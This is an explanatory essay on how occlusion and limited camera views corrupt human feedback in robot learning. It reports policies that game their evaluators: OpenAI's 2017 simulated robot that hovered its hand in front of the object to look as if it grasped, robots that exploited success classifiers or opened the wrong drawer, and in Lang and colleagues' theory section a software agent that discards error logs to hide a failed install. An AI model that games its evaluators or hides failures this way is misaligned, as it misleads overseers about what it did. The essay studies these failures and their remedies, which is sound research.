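# Occlusion and viewpoint limits in human feedback for robot learning

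## How robots learn from people's judgments, and what a camera leaves out

In robot learning from human feedback, a robot learns a task from people's judgments of its behaviour rather than from a formula an engineer wrote in advance. These methods are useful because it is very hard to define a clean table or a well-scrambled egg in terms of joint angles and sensor readings, yet most people can recognise one. Engineers show people what the robot did, collect their judgments, and adjust the robot's policy (the learned rule that maps what it senses to what it does) until people judge its behaviour to be better.

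The person judging a robot often watches through a single camera, which records only part of what happens when a robot arm handles a real object. If the missing part matters to the task, even a careful judgment can be wrong, and the robot still learns from it.

### Three forms of feedback

In a preference comparison, a person sees two stretches of robot behaviour and says which is better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues brought this method to modern neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They chose comparisons because people gave them far more consistently than numerical scores.

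A success label is a yes-or-no judgment that a trial achieved its task. In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a robot arm had 30 seconds to put a green container in a bowl, and a human operator marked each attempt as a success or a failure. Such labels take little effort to collect, but they are coarse. *HELP* (2026) points out that one real trial often mixes competent work, detours, repeated tries and useful recoveries, and a single mark for the whole trial treats them all alike.

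The third form is correction, in which a person takes over or adjusts the robot during a trial and the robot learns from the change. The person may push the arm into the right position or, as is now common, steer it through a control device (teleoperation). *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) stresses that the robot can learn from when people step in as well as how, and it describes earlier work that learns from the moments when nobody stepped in. With such a method, an operator who doesn't step in because the problem was out of sight gives the robot incorrect feedback.

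Most systems start from demonstrations, in which a person performs a task, usually by teleoperation, for the robot to imitate. A person giving a demonstration, like one judging the robot's behaviour through a camera, may lack information about what the robot is doing. Potter (2026) notes in *How to Train Your Robot* that people who steer a robot often can't feel the object in its grip.

### From one clip to a changed policy

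Suppose a household robot is learning to set a mug on a shelf. A camera films its attempts, and a program cuts two short clips from the footage. In clip A, the gripper lowers the mug all the way onto the shelf; in clip B, it lets go a few centimetres above it. A person watches both clips and picks A. The program stores the two clips with the person's choice.

Next comes the reward model, a neural network that learns to score behaviour from human judgments. It gives every moment of a clip a score, adds the scores up, and turns the difference between the two totals into a prediction of what the person will choose:

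P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

Here R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards of the two clips, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of their difference. Equal totals give a probability of 50 percent, a one-point lead for A gives 73 percent, and a three-point lead gives 95 percent. If the model scored the clips equally and the person chose A, training raises A's score and lowers B's. After a few hundred answers, the model can score clips that nobody has watched. A reinforcement learning algorithm, which tries out behaviour and strengthens whatever gets more reward, then changes the policy to raise that score. The new policy produces new clips, and the cycle repeats.

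The formula is the Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons, from 1952. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10 percent chance that the person answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the choice is obvious.

The formula does not account for a person missing something. R(A) is the total reward for what happened in clip A, but the person chose based on what appeared on the screen. Suppose that in clip A the mug cracked a glass behind it, hidden by the gripper. The person still prefers A, and the reward model learns to assign a high reward to the neat-looking descent. The formula does allow for random errors, which average out over many comparisons, but everyone who looks through the same camera misses the same glass, so collecting more answers does not correct the mistake. As Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) observe in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, earlier theory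 assumed that the human sees the full state of the world.

The 2017 experiments ran entirely in simulation, on Atari games and simulated robot bodies. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence task description and then compared clips lasting one to two seconds, taking three to five seconds per answer. They could also rate two clips as equal. If they said they couldn't compare a pair, the program dropped it, but this only protects against a bad view if the person realises the view is bad. To save effort, the program trained several reward models at once and mostly showed people pairs for which the models' predictions differed. With 700 human answers per task, the method came close to ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward on the simulated robots.

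In the best-known result, a simulated robot called Hopper learned to do backflips one after another from about 900 judgments, which the researchers made themselves in under an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that this took about 70 hours of simulated practice, and that a reward the team spent two hours writing by hand produced a less elegant backflip.

A backflip is an easy case for the method because nearly everything that matters about it is visible on camera. Christiano and colleagues had already encountered harder cases. Short clips of the game Qbert could confuse the people judging them, and OpenAI reported a simulated robot that only appeared to grasp its object.

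### A current system on real robots

Robots that work with real objects still learn mainly from demonstrations. But *HELP* describes how developers increasingly also train them on the robots' own trials, with people adding success labels and corrections. A well-documented example is π\*0.6, a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence. The model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs arm movements. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) trained it to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes.

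Training on a task begins with demonstrations. The robot then attempts the task many times. An expert operator watches some of these attempts and takes over when things go wrong. Each of two rounds of box assembly included 600 attempts without help and 360 with interventions. People label each attempt as a success or a failure. The reward is minus one for every time step until the end, when it is zero if the attempt was labeled a success or a large penalty if it was labeled a failure. A second network, the value function, learns from these rewards to estimate how many steps remain until success.

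The value function connects a verdict at the end of a trial to a mistake made much earlier. Physical Intelligence's *π\*0.6* (2025) gives the example of a portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee in an espresso machine. If the robot grips it at a bad angle, the problem only appears later, when the portafilter will not go into the machine. A good value function's forecast drops at the grasp. Actions that improve the forecast by more than a set threshold get the tag "Advantage: positive", and the rest get a negative one. The policy trains on all the tagged actions, and in use it always receives the positive tag.

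The system does not apply this test to corrections and tags them all as positive. In an earlier version of the paper, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) call this reasonable, assuming that experts always give good corrections. The 2026 version acknowledges that operators cannot guarantee the best behaviour, and Physical Intelligence says the value of corrections depends on a person spotting the right moment to step in.

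Learning from its own attempts more than doubled the robot's output per hour on the espresso task and the harder laundry task, and success rates passed 90 percent on every task except the harder laundry. In a smaller test, Amin and colleagues counted a folded T-shirt as a success only if the collar was centred and faced up, and they started the robot from a position in which it often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97 percent of the time. The policy learned to meet the labelling criterion, so what that criterion leaves out matters a good deal. The reward also penalises every time step, so a quicker motion that bumps a cup scores better if nobody notices the bump.

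The robot's view is also limited. It receives its joint and gripper positions and images from three cameras, one mounted between the arms and one on each wrist, but no force or touch readings. According to a footnote in the 2025 version, the mathematics treats these observations as a complete description of the situation, a common simplification that is not true in general.

Newer systems use the same basic method at a larger scale. In *Learning While Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one policy on a fleet of 16 two-armed robots, with a reward of 1 for a successful trial and 0 otherwise. The policy averaged 95 percent success over eight tasks. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a single general model that matches the specialised π\*0.6 models, partly by learning from experience recorded with those models.

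Labels have also become more detailed. *π0.7* (2026) reports that, for the new model, people score the quality of a trial from 1 to 5 and mark the segments that contain mistakes. *FLORA* (2026) trains a reward model on human annotations of trials filmed by several synchronized cameras. Its scale counts an unsafe event or a destructive mistake as failure even if the robot recovers later. More detailed labels can convey more of what the annotator saw, but they can't include anything the annotator had no way of seeing.

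### Five things a judge can miss

The most familiar problem is occlusion, where something blocks the camera's view. For example, when a robot reaches into a cupboard, its forearm may hide the gripper just as the mug it is holding touches the plates behind. The arm often blocks the view because it has to be close to the object the robot is handling.

A camera also misses what happens out of frame. If it points at the sink, it won't show the robot's elbow pushing a glass off the far end of the counter. A recording can also end too soon. *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated safety tests, describes a robot dropping an orange onto a plate from too high. The trial can register as a success before the orange bounces or rolls away, so the tests continue for five seconds after the robot reaches the goal.

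Depth ambiguity arises when a single image doesn't show how far apart two things are along the line of sight. In an idealised camera, a point at sideways distance X and depth Z appears in the image at a position proportional to X/Z, so doubling both leaves that position unchanged. A spoon held in front of a jar can therefore look as if it is in the jar. Shadows and familiar sizes help a person guess the depth, but they don't always resolve the ambiguity.

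Some events are too brief or too small for a video to show. At 30 frames a second, frames are 33 milliseconds apart, and a knife handle can tap a wine glass and move away in less time than that. The chip it leaves in the rim may be smaller than a pixel.

Last, some facts are invisible from any angle. No camera position shows how hard a gripper squeezes a jar, whether the pan it puts down on a plastic mat is hot, or whether the phone it dropped is broken inside. A peach may look perfect when the robot sets it down but show a bruise the next day.

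The remedy depends on what the camera misses. A second camera helps with the first three kinds, because from the side it can see past the arm, take in the rest of the counter and settle the depth. It must be placed carefully, since two cameras on the same side may share a blocked view. For brief or tiny events, a faster or closer camera helps more than an additional one. More cameras do little for the last kind, where the judge needs a touch or temperature sensor, or a later inspection of the object. Even this kind is sometimes visible, since a hard squeeze shows on a sponge, though not on a glass jar.

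### False success and unsafe success

Missing information can make a success label misleading in two ways. In a false success, the annotator labels a trial successful although the robot did not do the task, for example because a spoon in front of a jar appears to be inside it. In an unsafe success, the robot did the task, but with damage, a collision, excessive force or a near miss.

Luo and colleagues illustrate the second with a coffee can that a robot has to move onto a plate. A bottle is resting on the can. The robot takes the can, the bottle falls, and a conventional check still records a success because the can reached the plate. The label is correct as far as it goes. It answers only whether the can arrived. Luo and colleagues therefore split the usual figure in two:

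success rate = safe success rate + unsafe success rate

A robot with a 90 percent success rate could have done harm in none of its successful trials or in all of them, because the rate does not measure harm. *MANIGUARD* (2026), another set of robot safety tests, sorts trials into four classes by whether they succeeded and whether they were safe. It warns that a robot can collect "safe" failures by barely touching anything. Both schemes start from a fixed test of whether the robot reached its goal. If that test records a false success, splitting the successes afterwards will not reveal the error.

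The two also need different checks. A person can often catch a false success by inspecting the end state, such as by looking in the jar. An unsafe success may leave no evidence, because a near miss does not change the scene, so the check has to cover the whole motion.

Whether a spill makes a trial an unsafe success or a failure depends on how the task's success criteria are written. Amin and colleagues count an espresso trial as failed if the robot drops the portafilter or spills the coffee. Under that rule, an annotator who overlooks a spill records a false success, even if a full cup stands on the counter. Strict criteria like these are a good idea, but applying them correctly depends on how well the annotator can see the spill.

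## A robot that only appeared to grasp, and similar reported cases

In June 2017, OpenAI described a simulated robot that had learned to look as though it was holding an object. The researchers were using preference comparisons to teach it to grasp, but it instead placed its manipulator (the hand at the end of its arm) between the camera and the object. On the screen the hand overlapped the object, and the evaluators mistook this for a grasp. The team addressed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

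Little else about the case is on record. OpenAI's blog post covers it in a few sentences and a short animation. The post doesn't report how many comparisons went wrong, how often the robot only appeared to grasp, or how well it grasped once the lines were in place. The research paper behind the post, by Christiano and colleagues, has no grasping task. The story has since spread widely. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) retell it among 26 anecdotes about surprising machine behaviour and blame the single camera angle. Their account draws on the same post, so it is not a second observation.

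One report shows that the failure can happen but not how often, because nobody published a count of the runs in which the robot grasped properly. The wider literature doesn't give a frequency either. Dharna and colleagues note that researchers mostly share such stories informally, and 16 of their 26 anecdotes were newly documented. There are probably more cases than have been published, but nobody knows how many. The 2017 case also comes from a simulation, and footage of a real hand may contain shadows and textures that reveal the gap between the hand and the object.

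The evaluators didn't notice that the robot was only appearing to grasp the object. Someone who sees a hand over an object may well believe they have witnessed a grasp, so the written instructions for the paper's other tasks, which told contractors to judge only events they had actually witnessed, might not have prevented the mistake. The researchers did anticipate a related problem and removed the usual penalty for large motor torques from their simulated tasks, because a person watching a video cannot see torque.

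### Fifteen centimetres that the camera doesn't show

Putting numbers on depth ambiguity shows how large a gap can disappear. A point at sideways distance X and depth Z appears this many pixels from the centre of the image:

x = f · X / Z

Here f is the focal length in pixels. Suppose f is 600, the hand is one metre from the camera, and the block it should be holding is 15 cm further away along the same line of sight. If both are straight ahead, X is zero for each and both appear at the centre of the image. The gap also produces no sideways shift when they are off to one side. A hand at X = 0.20 m and Z = 1.00 m appears 120 pixels from the centre, and so does a block at X = 0.23 m and Z = 1.15 m.

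A camera at right angles to that line, one metre from the gap, would show the gap as 600 × 0.15 / 1.00 = 90 pixels wide. That is about a seventh of the width of a 640-pixel image, and easy to see. A much smaller move also helps. If the original camera swings 30 degrees around the hand, the gap appears about 40 pixels wide, and even 10 degrees gives about 14.

The block's apparent size in the front view gives one clue to its distance. A block 5 cm wide covers 30 pixels at one metre and 26 pixels at 1.15 metres. An evaluator who knew the block's exact width could work out its distance from that four-pixel difference, but this would be hard to do while comparing short clips, especially when the hand covers part of the block.

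OpenAI doesn't explain exactly how the white lines helped. A line at a fixed place in a scene generally lets the viewer see whether the hand and the block are on the same side of it. Lines are easy to draw in a simulation, and tape on a table could serve a similar purpose in a laboratory. However, they help only with depth, so a hand that surrounds a block without gripping it could still appear to grasp it. OpenAI's *Learning dexterity* describes a later robot hand, Dactyl, with three cameras around it "to resolve ambiguities and occlusion" when a neural network estimates the object's position.

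### Why training finds the pose

Training can produce this behaviour without any intent to deceive, although OpenAI's statement that such policies "trick the evaluators" makes it sound deliberate. To grasp a block, the robot has to bring its fingers to the right place, close them and keep hold, whereas hovering in front of the block only requires getting its hand roughly into position. While the robot is still moving more or less at random, it will hover far more often than it grasps.

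Some invented numbers show what happens next. Suppose that before training the robot hovers in 2 percent of trials, grasps in 0.02 percent, and does neither in the rest. Evaluators can't tell hovering from grasping, so the reward model gives both a score of 1 and everything else 0. Many training methods raise the reward while a penalty keeps the policy close to its starting behaviour. The best policy under that arrangement has a simple form:

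new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the weight of both hovering and grasping by about 22,000. Once the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, the robot hovers in 98.8 percent of trials, grasps in 1.0 percent and does neither in 0.2 percent. The average score is almost perfect, but hovering is still 100 times as common as grasping, as it was at the start, because the two earn the same reward.

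If the evaluators had a side view and scored hovering as zero, the same calculation would produce a grasp in about four out of five trials. The 2017 algorithm differed in details, but it too could use only the scores it received. Lang and colleagues later formally defined this kind of failure, which they call deceptive inflation.

Spreading comparisons across training fixes a different problem from the apparent grasp, which more comparisons from the same camera would not have fixed. Christiano and colleagues found that when they collected judgments only at the start, the policy could exploit gaps in what the reward model had learned. In Pong, for example, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. Collecting judgments throughout training prevented this, because a person who sees an endless rally can mark it down.

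### Success classifiers on physical robots

There are few first-hand accounts of a close match to the 2017 case on a physical robot, where the robot learned to exploit a blocked view and a person kept rewarding it. Researchers have reported more about a related problem, where a policy exploits a success classifier. This is a network that learns from example images to estimate the probability that a task is complete, and that probability serves as the robot's reward.

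Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, warned that a policy can learn to exploit such a classifier just as it can exploit a hand-written reward. The classifier is reliable only on images similar to its training examples. A robot that practises for hours will produce other images, and if the classifier wrongly scores one as a success, the policy learns to produce it again. To prevent this, they kept retraining the classifier during practice, using the policy's own behaviour as examples of failure.

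Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, studied the same problem on a physical Sawyer arm that had to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box and slot a book into a shelf. For each task, people supplied 80 images of a successful result. With an ordinary classifier as the reward, the trained robot failed all ten test trials on all three tasks. The researchers then had a person periodically check whether the image with the highest success score really showed a completed task. They chose high-scoring images because only an image classified as a success can be a false success. With 25 to 75 of these checks per run, plus the retraining that Fu and colleagues had proposed, the robot succeeded in every test trial.

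Those 30 failures don't prove that the robot fooled the classifier each time, because a robot can also fail when it hasn't learned anything. In Singh and colleagues' simulated experiments, policies that received the true success signal also failed in most runs on two of the three tasks, probably because a yes-or-no signal gives an untrained policy little guidance.

In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues at DeepMind (2019) had people watch videos of a Sawyer arm and draw a curve showing how far the task had progressed at each moment. The team then trained a reward model on these curves. They report that early policies "often exploit 'delusions'", undesired behaviours to which the model gave high rewards. An annotator drew new curves for some of these trials, and the team retrained the reward model and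 the policy. This usually took two or three rounds per task. The paper doesn't count the delusions, but "often" suggests they were routine. The remedy depends on the annotator recognising the bad behaviour on video, so it would not have worked on the 2017 robot without a better view.

Later systems take precautions from the start. *SERL* (2024), which presents a software package for training real robots, repeats the warning that some states fool the classifier and offers the retraining method of Fu and colleagues. Its successor, HIL-SERL, relies more on preparation. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) use cameras on the robot's wrist and add side cameras when the wrist view misses part of the scene. They typically collect about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes,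 and gather more if the classifier makes mistakes. The classifiers generally exceed 95 percent accuracy, and the trained robots reached 100 percent success on every task, with people stepping in during training on most of them. After the robot had assembled parts of a computer, the researchers also had a check that no camera could provide, because the computer booted.

In *EvoHIL*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) changed the lighting for six tasks on two kinds of robot arm and found that a fixed success classifier then agreed poorly with people's confirmations of success. Their system keeps updating the classifier from those confirmations and withholds the automatic reward until several frames in a row score above a high threshold. This works well against brief false positives. If each frame had an independent 5 percent chance of a false positive, three in a row would occur only once in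 8,000 tries. The threshold rule gives less protection when the view is blocked, because a gripper that hides an empty socket hides it in every frame. The system also treats each human confirmation as correct, so an operator who confirms a false success trains the classifier to make the same mistake.

### The wrong drawer

In the best-measured case, *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one behind HIL-SERL) trained policies in simulation to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a model that estimates the probability of success from eight frames of a trial and a written instruction. Over five training runs, the success rate rose by about 10 percentage points, from 17 percent. The share of trials in which the robot failed the task but opened the upper drawer rose by 11 points, from 14 percent. When the reward came from the simulator's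 record of the middle drawer instead, success rose by 14 points and the wrong-drawer rate barely changed.

The team then ran the policies on a physical Franka arm, with 120 trials for each row below.

| Reward used in training | Opened the middle drawer | Failed and opened the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record of the drawer | 20.0% | 10.0% |
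| Robometer with re-rendered frames | 18.3% | 10.8% |

The wrong-drawer rate was 14 percentage points higher with Robometer than with the simulator's record, but there were few trials, and the 95 percent interval runs from about 4 to 25 points. Anyone who checked only the success rate would have concluded that training had worked.

The explanation is the same as for the hovering hand. Most of the starting policy's failures accomplished very little, so they scored low. Opening either drawer looked like progress and scored much higher, so training replaced idle trials with trials that opened one drawer or the other. *CriticHack* also used this reasoning to predict which of three arrangements would lead a robot to stack the wrong cube in a task that called for a particular one. Wrong stacks rose from 20 to 69 percent of trials in that arrangement and didn't rise in the other two.

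Both drawers were in view in the drawer experiment, and a person watching would have noticed the error, so the experiment provides little evidence about occlusion. It is good evidence that a policy can learn to satisfy a camera-based judge without completing the task, and that this behavior carries over to a physical robot. The 24 percent figure is for a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open.

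The remedy in the table's last row changes the frames the judge receives. Before scoring a trial, the program renders them again with every object that the instruction doesn't name back in its original position, so pulling the upper drawer earns no reward. This is straightforward in a simulator, which records where everything is. In a real kitchen, it may be simpler to measure the result directly, for example with a sensor on the middle drawer, which would register nothing when the robot pulled the upper one. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a review of lessons from several robot projects, lists extra sensors in the environment among the ways those projects avoided having to learn a reward. It also warns that policies can exploit a learned reward even when the reward continues to be learned throughout training.

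## The theory of feedback from partial observations

A hand holding a block and a hand hovering in front of it can look the same on camera. Lang and colleagues studied training based on human judgments of such incomplete views under otherwise ideal conditions, where the evaluator answers consistently, comparisons are unlimited, and the algorithm finds the policy with the highest score. They proved that if this training selects a worse policy over the best one, the worse policy makes its results look better than they are, gives up real value to avoid looking worse than it is, or does both. Their examples come from software, but most of the argument also applies to a robot on camera.

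### The score that training maximises

Let s be the complete record of a trial, including every position, contact and force. The return G(s) is the total reward the evaluator would give the trial if they knew everything about it. A policy's true value, J, is its average return over the trials it produces.

The evaluator sees only a recording, o, and different trials can produce the same recording. So they form a belief, B(s | o), which is the probability they assign to each possible trial s after watching o. To them, the recording is worth the average return under that belief:

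V(o) = Σ B(s | o) · G(s)

The sum runs over all possible trials. The usual choice formula still applies, except that the evaluator compares values of V instead of true returns.

The training program, however, treats each choice as a comparison between the trials themselves. Turning the choice formula around shows what it learns. The logarithm of the odds that the evaluator prefers recording o to recording o′ equals V(o) − V(o′). Pick one trial as a fixed reference and compare every other trial with it. For each trial, the program obtains V(o) minus the same constant, and subtracting a constant from every score doesn't change which policy is best. Lang and colleagues call the result the observation return:

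G_obs(s) = V(o), where o is the recording of trial s

Reinforcement learning then maximises the average of G_obs, written J_obs, instead of J. Direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same flaw.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

An evaluator can be wrong about a trial in either direction:

overestimation: E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

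underestimation: E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

Averaging these over a policy's trials gives the policy's own E⁺ and E⁻. Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with a reference policy, here the one with the highest true value. A policy shows deceptive inflation if its J_obs and E⁺ are both higher than the reference's. It shows overjustification if its J and E⁻ are both lower.

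Overjustification is the less intuitive failure, because the evaluator ends up better informed. The paper's example is a PhD student who meets an adviser for one hour a week. The student could summarise last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour on what to do next. If the student instead spends the whole hour on last week's work, the adviser learns more about it, but the student gets no help with the next steps.

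The main result, Theorem 4.5, compares a policy that maximizes J_obs but not J with one that maximizes J but not J_obs. If a given trial always produces the same recording, the first policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the second.

The proof uses the identity J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻, which holds for any policy because the two errors together make up the whole gap between apparent and true value. The first policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the second, so its gap is larger, and it must have a higher E⁺ or a lower E⁻. A higher E⁺ along with a higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a lower E⁻ along with a lower J is overjustification.

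*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of language agents, restates the result as an inequality. Compared with the best policy, the selected policy must gain at least as much from evaluation error as it loses in true value.

An overestimate alone doesn't prove that training has gone wrong. Lang and colleagues construct cases in which people overestimate the best policy and others in which they underestimate a poor one. They also show that a policy can learn to hide problems it didn't cause. In one example, it gives up reward to conceal an unlucky start. Similarly, a robot picking up a mug that was already chipped might learn to turn the chip away from the camera.

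### Grasp, hover, or grasp and show

An illustration with invented numbers shows how one camera can lead to either failure. A robot has three options:

- **Grasp.** The robot tries to pick up a block. This works 60 percent of the time and is worth 1 when it does. A failed grasp is visible and worth 0.
- **Hover.** The robot holds its hand in front of the block. This is worth 0 but looks exactly like a held block.
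- **Grasp and show.** The robot tries to grasp and, if it succeeds, turns the block so that the camera clearly shows the grip. The extra movement costs 0.2, so a success is worth 0.8.

When the evaluator sees what looks like a held block, they believe with probability q that the grasp is real, so they give that image a score of q. Hovering always produces the image and scores q. A plain grasp produces it 60 percent of the time and scores 0.6q. Grasping and showing scores 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 regardless of q, because the evaluator doesn't have to guess whether the grasp is real.

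| Option | True value | Learned score | Score if q = 0.9 | Score if q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 0.60 | 0.6q | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| Hover | 0 | q | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Grasp and show | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Hovering scores highest when q is above 0.48, and below that, grasping and showing does. The plain grasp is the best option but never scores highest, because it scores q only when it works, while hovering scores q every time.

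Making the evaluator more trusting or more suspicious can't solve this, because the robot learns to hover if the evaluator is trusting and to spend time proving itself if the evaluator is suspicious. Lang and colleagues give an abstract example with the same structure and show that no way of answering the comparisons leads to the best option, because the evaluator must treat identical recordings identically. Reducing the penalty for showing the block helps a little. With no penalty, showing the block would score 0.6, the same as a plain grasp, but hovering would still win with any evaluator whose q was above 0.6.

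The evaluator's errors show which kind of failure each one is. The evaluator never overestimates the plain grasp, but underestimates it by an average of 0.6 × (1 − q) because they doubt its successes. Hovering has an overestimation of q, so when it wins it is deceptive inflation. Grasping and showing is estimated correctly but has a lower true value than the plain grasp, so when it wins it is overjustification. Unless q is exactly 1, hovering also meets the formal definition of overjustification, because it has no successes to underestimate and so has less underestimation than the plain grasp. The definition is broader than its name suggests, since the robot proves nothing by hovering. One of the paper's software policies also meets both definitions.

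If grasping worked every time, it would score q, the same as hovering. Theorem 4.5 would not apply, because the best policy would tie for the highest score as long as q was above 0.8, so that showing did not score higher. A robot could still end up hovering, because hovering is easier to find by trial and error.

A second camera that distinguishes holding from hovering restores the right order. The evaluator values a real grasp at 1 and a hover at 0, so the learned scores match the true values of 0.6, 0 and 0.48. The camera can leave parts of the scene hidden as long as outcomes with different values look different.

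In principle, an evaluator could make up for not seeing the outcome by knowing the policy. Lang and colleagues show that J_obs equals J if the evaluator knows exactly which policy produced the recording, understands how the environment behaves and reasons perfectly about both. An evaluator who knew that this robot always hovers would give it no credit for images in which it appears to hold the object. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, and the policy also keeps changing during training.

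### What remains unknown when the belief is known

Part of the problem is that the training program ignores the evaluator's limited view. Lang and colleagues show that if engineers know B, building it into the program can help, but that the feedback may still leave the true return undetermined.

Take the robot again, with q = 0.9. The program learns that a held-looking picture is worth 0.9 to the evaluator, and it knows how the evaluator arrived at that number:

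0.9 × (value of holding) + 0.1 × (value of hovering) = 0.9

The comparisons are consistent with a value of 1 for holding and 0 for hovering. They are also consistent with a value of 0 for holding and 9 for hovering, in which case the robot should hover. Because the comparisons determine only the average value, more feedback on the same picture cannot rule out the second answer.

Theorem 5.2 shows in general that, even with unlimited comparisons and a known belief, feedback determines the return only up to a constant and a set of changes that the paper calls the ambiguity. This set consists of the changes that average to zero under the evaluator's belief for every recording and that can be produced by assigning rewards to individual states of the world. In linear algebra notation, the ambiguity is ker **B** ∩ im **Γ**, where **B** is the matrix of beliefs and **Γ** is the matrix that sums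 the rewards of states into returns.

The second condition sometimes removes the ambiguity. Suppose the program is also given the exact penalty for turning the block, 0.2. The evaluator values a clearly shown grasp at 0.8, so an ordinary grasp must be worth 1. The equation above then gives hovering a value of 0.

Lang and colleagues prove that, if there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed belief causes only a limited error in the inferred return. In the robot example, suppose the true q is 0.9 but the program assumes 0.8. It then infers that hovering is worth (0.9 − 0.8) / 0.2 = 0.5, which is below the 0.6 that a plain grasp earns on average, so the robot still grasps. If the program assumes 0.7, it infers 0.67 and the robot hovers. The two options tie when the assumed q is 0.75, so the program can underestimate the evaluator's trust by up to 0.15 before the robot chooses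 the wrong one.

The paper tests these ideas on two small simulated installation tasks. In the first, a software agent installs a graphics driver and then CUDA, a package for computing on graphics cards. The evaluator sees only a log. The agent can install CUDA normally or install it while discarding any error messages, so that a failed attempt leaves the same log as no attempt. Suppose the installation works half the time, and an evaluator who sees no message about CUDA thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the agent hid a failure. With the paper's rewards, installing normally earns 3.5 on average, while hiding errors earns 3.0 but appears to the evaluator to earn 4.5. Standard training therefore selects the agent that hides its errors. It would select normal installation only if the evaluator put the chance of a hidden failure above 83 percent.

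In the second task, the agent installs the programming language Python and then NumPy, a package for numerical work. A normal installation of NumPy produces no message if it succeeds, so the evaluator can't tell a successful installation from no attempt. Training with a sceptical evaluator produces an agent that prints long, unwanted logs, while training with a trusting one produces an agent that doesn't install NumPy.

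Lang and colleagues ran two versions of each task and compared standard training with training that modelled the evaluator's view correctly. Modelling the view found the best policy in three of the four cases, while standard training never found it. Modelling the view failed in the CUDA case above because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was set to discard errors, so the feedback determined only the average value of the two. The theory fully explains two of the three successes. In the third, it also predicted some ambiguity, and the researchers attribute the good result to luck.

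These tests simulated the evaluator with a formula and gave the program the evaluator's exact beliefs and its exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of possible trials. They therefore check the mathematics under ideal conditions, but don't show whether the method would work with real people, whose beliefs an engineer would have to estimate. Modeling the evaluator's view correctly doesn't always help, either. In another example in the paper, a return function fits all the feedback but leads to a worse policy than standard training would.

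### Modelling beliefs about features

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) assumes that people watching a robot think in terms of features, such as whether the robot holds the ball. This is simpler than assuming that they assign probabilities to every possible sequence of joint angles and forces, which nobody does. Each feature has a weight that reflects how much the person cares about it. The true return is the sum of the weights of the features that are present, while the person's feedback is the sum of the weights of the features they believe are present.

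They apply this to the 2017 grasping case. If the program accounts for the evaluator's belief that the hand was holding the ball, it can credit the positive feedback to holding the ball rather than to hovering in front of it.

For this to work, the evaluator must sometimes notice each feature that matters. In one of the paper's examples, a person judges pieces of computer code and never spots a security flaw. Their feedback is the same however much they dislike such flaws, so the program can't learn how much weight they give to flaws and might even reward them. Adding one piece of code in which the person spots the flaw removes the ambiguity, even if they still miss it elsewhere. The general condition, in Theorem 2.11, is that the program can reconstruct the true features of every possible trial by adding and subtracting multiples of the feature lists that the evaluator has believed at some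 point.

For a robot, the corresponding flaw might be a crack in a mug. Suppose an evaluator gives 1 point for placing the mug well and subtracts 3 if it is cracked. They score a trial with a visible crack at −2, and the program works out both weights from this trial and an undamaged one. When the gripper hides a crack in a later trial, the evaluator gives that trial 1 point. The program can use the weights it learned from the clear views to correct the score to −2, but only if it has another way to detect the crack, such as a side camera or a microphone, and has information that the evaluator missed it.

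Writing down a person's features and beliefs by hand would be difficult, and Li and colleagues object that hand-specified beliefs don't carry over to open-ended tasks. Lang and Forré prove that the program doesn't need the person's exact belief model, only one that can represent everything the true model can and leaves no ambiguity. To avoid specifying beliefs by hand, they propose building such a model from the internal activity of a large neural network. One copy of the network would process the full trial, and another would process only what the person saw, perhaps with an instruction to think like a typical human evaluator. The program would learn weights that predict the person's feedback from the second copy's activity, then apply those weights to the first copy's activity.

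The paper reports no experiments with this proposal and describes imitating human beliefs as its most speculative part. A blocked camera may be one of the easier cases. If the footage doesn't show something, the network can't see it any better than the person can, so its beliefs may be wrong in the same way. Its beliefs would still have to match the person's guess about what is behind the gripper.

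### Judging after the consequences

Another approach is to ask for the judgment later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that people who rate an AI system right after using it are partly predicting how things will turn out, and that the system can influence this prediction. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, simulates what would happen next and then collects the rating. The simulation doesn't depend on what the system told the user, so the system gains nothing by raising false hopes.

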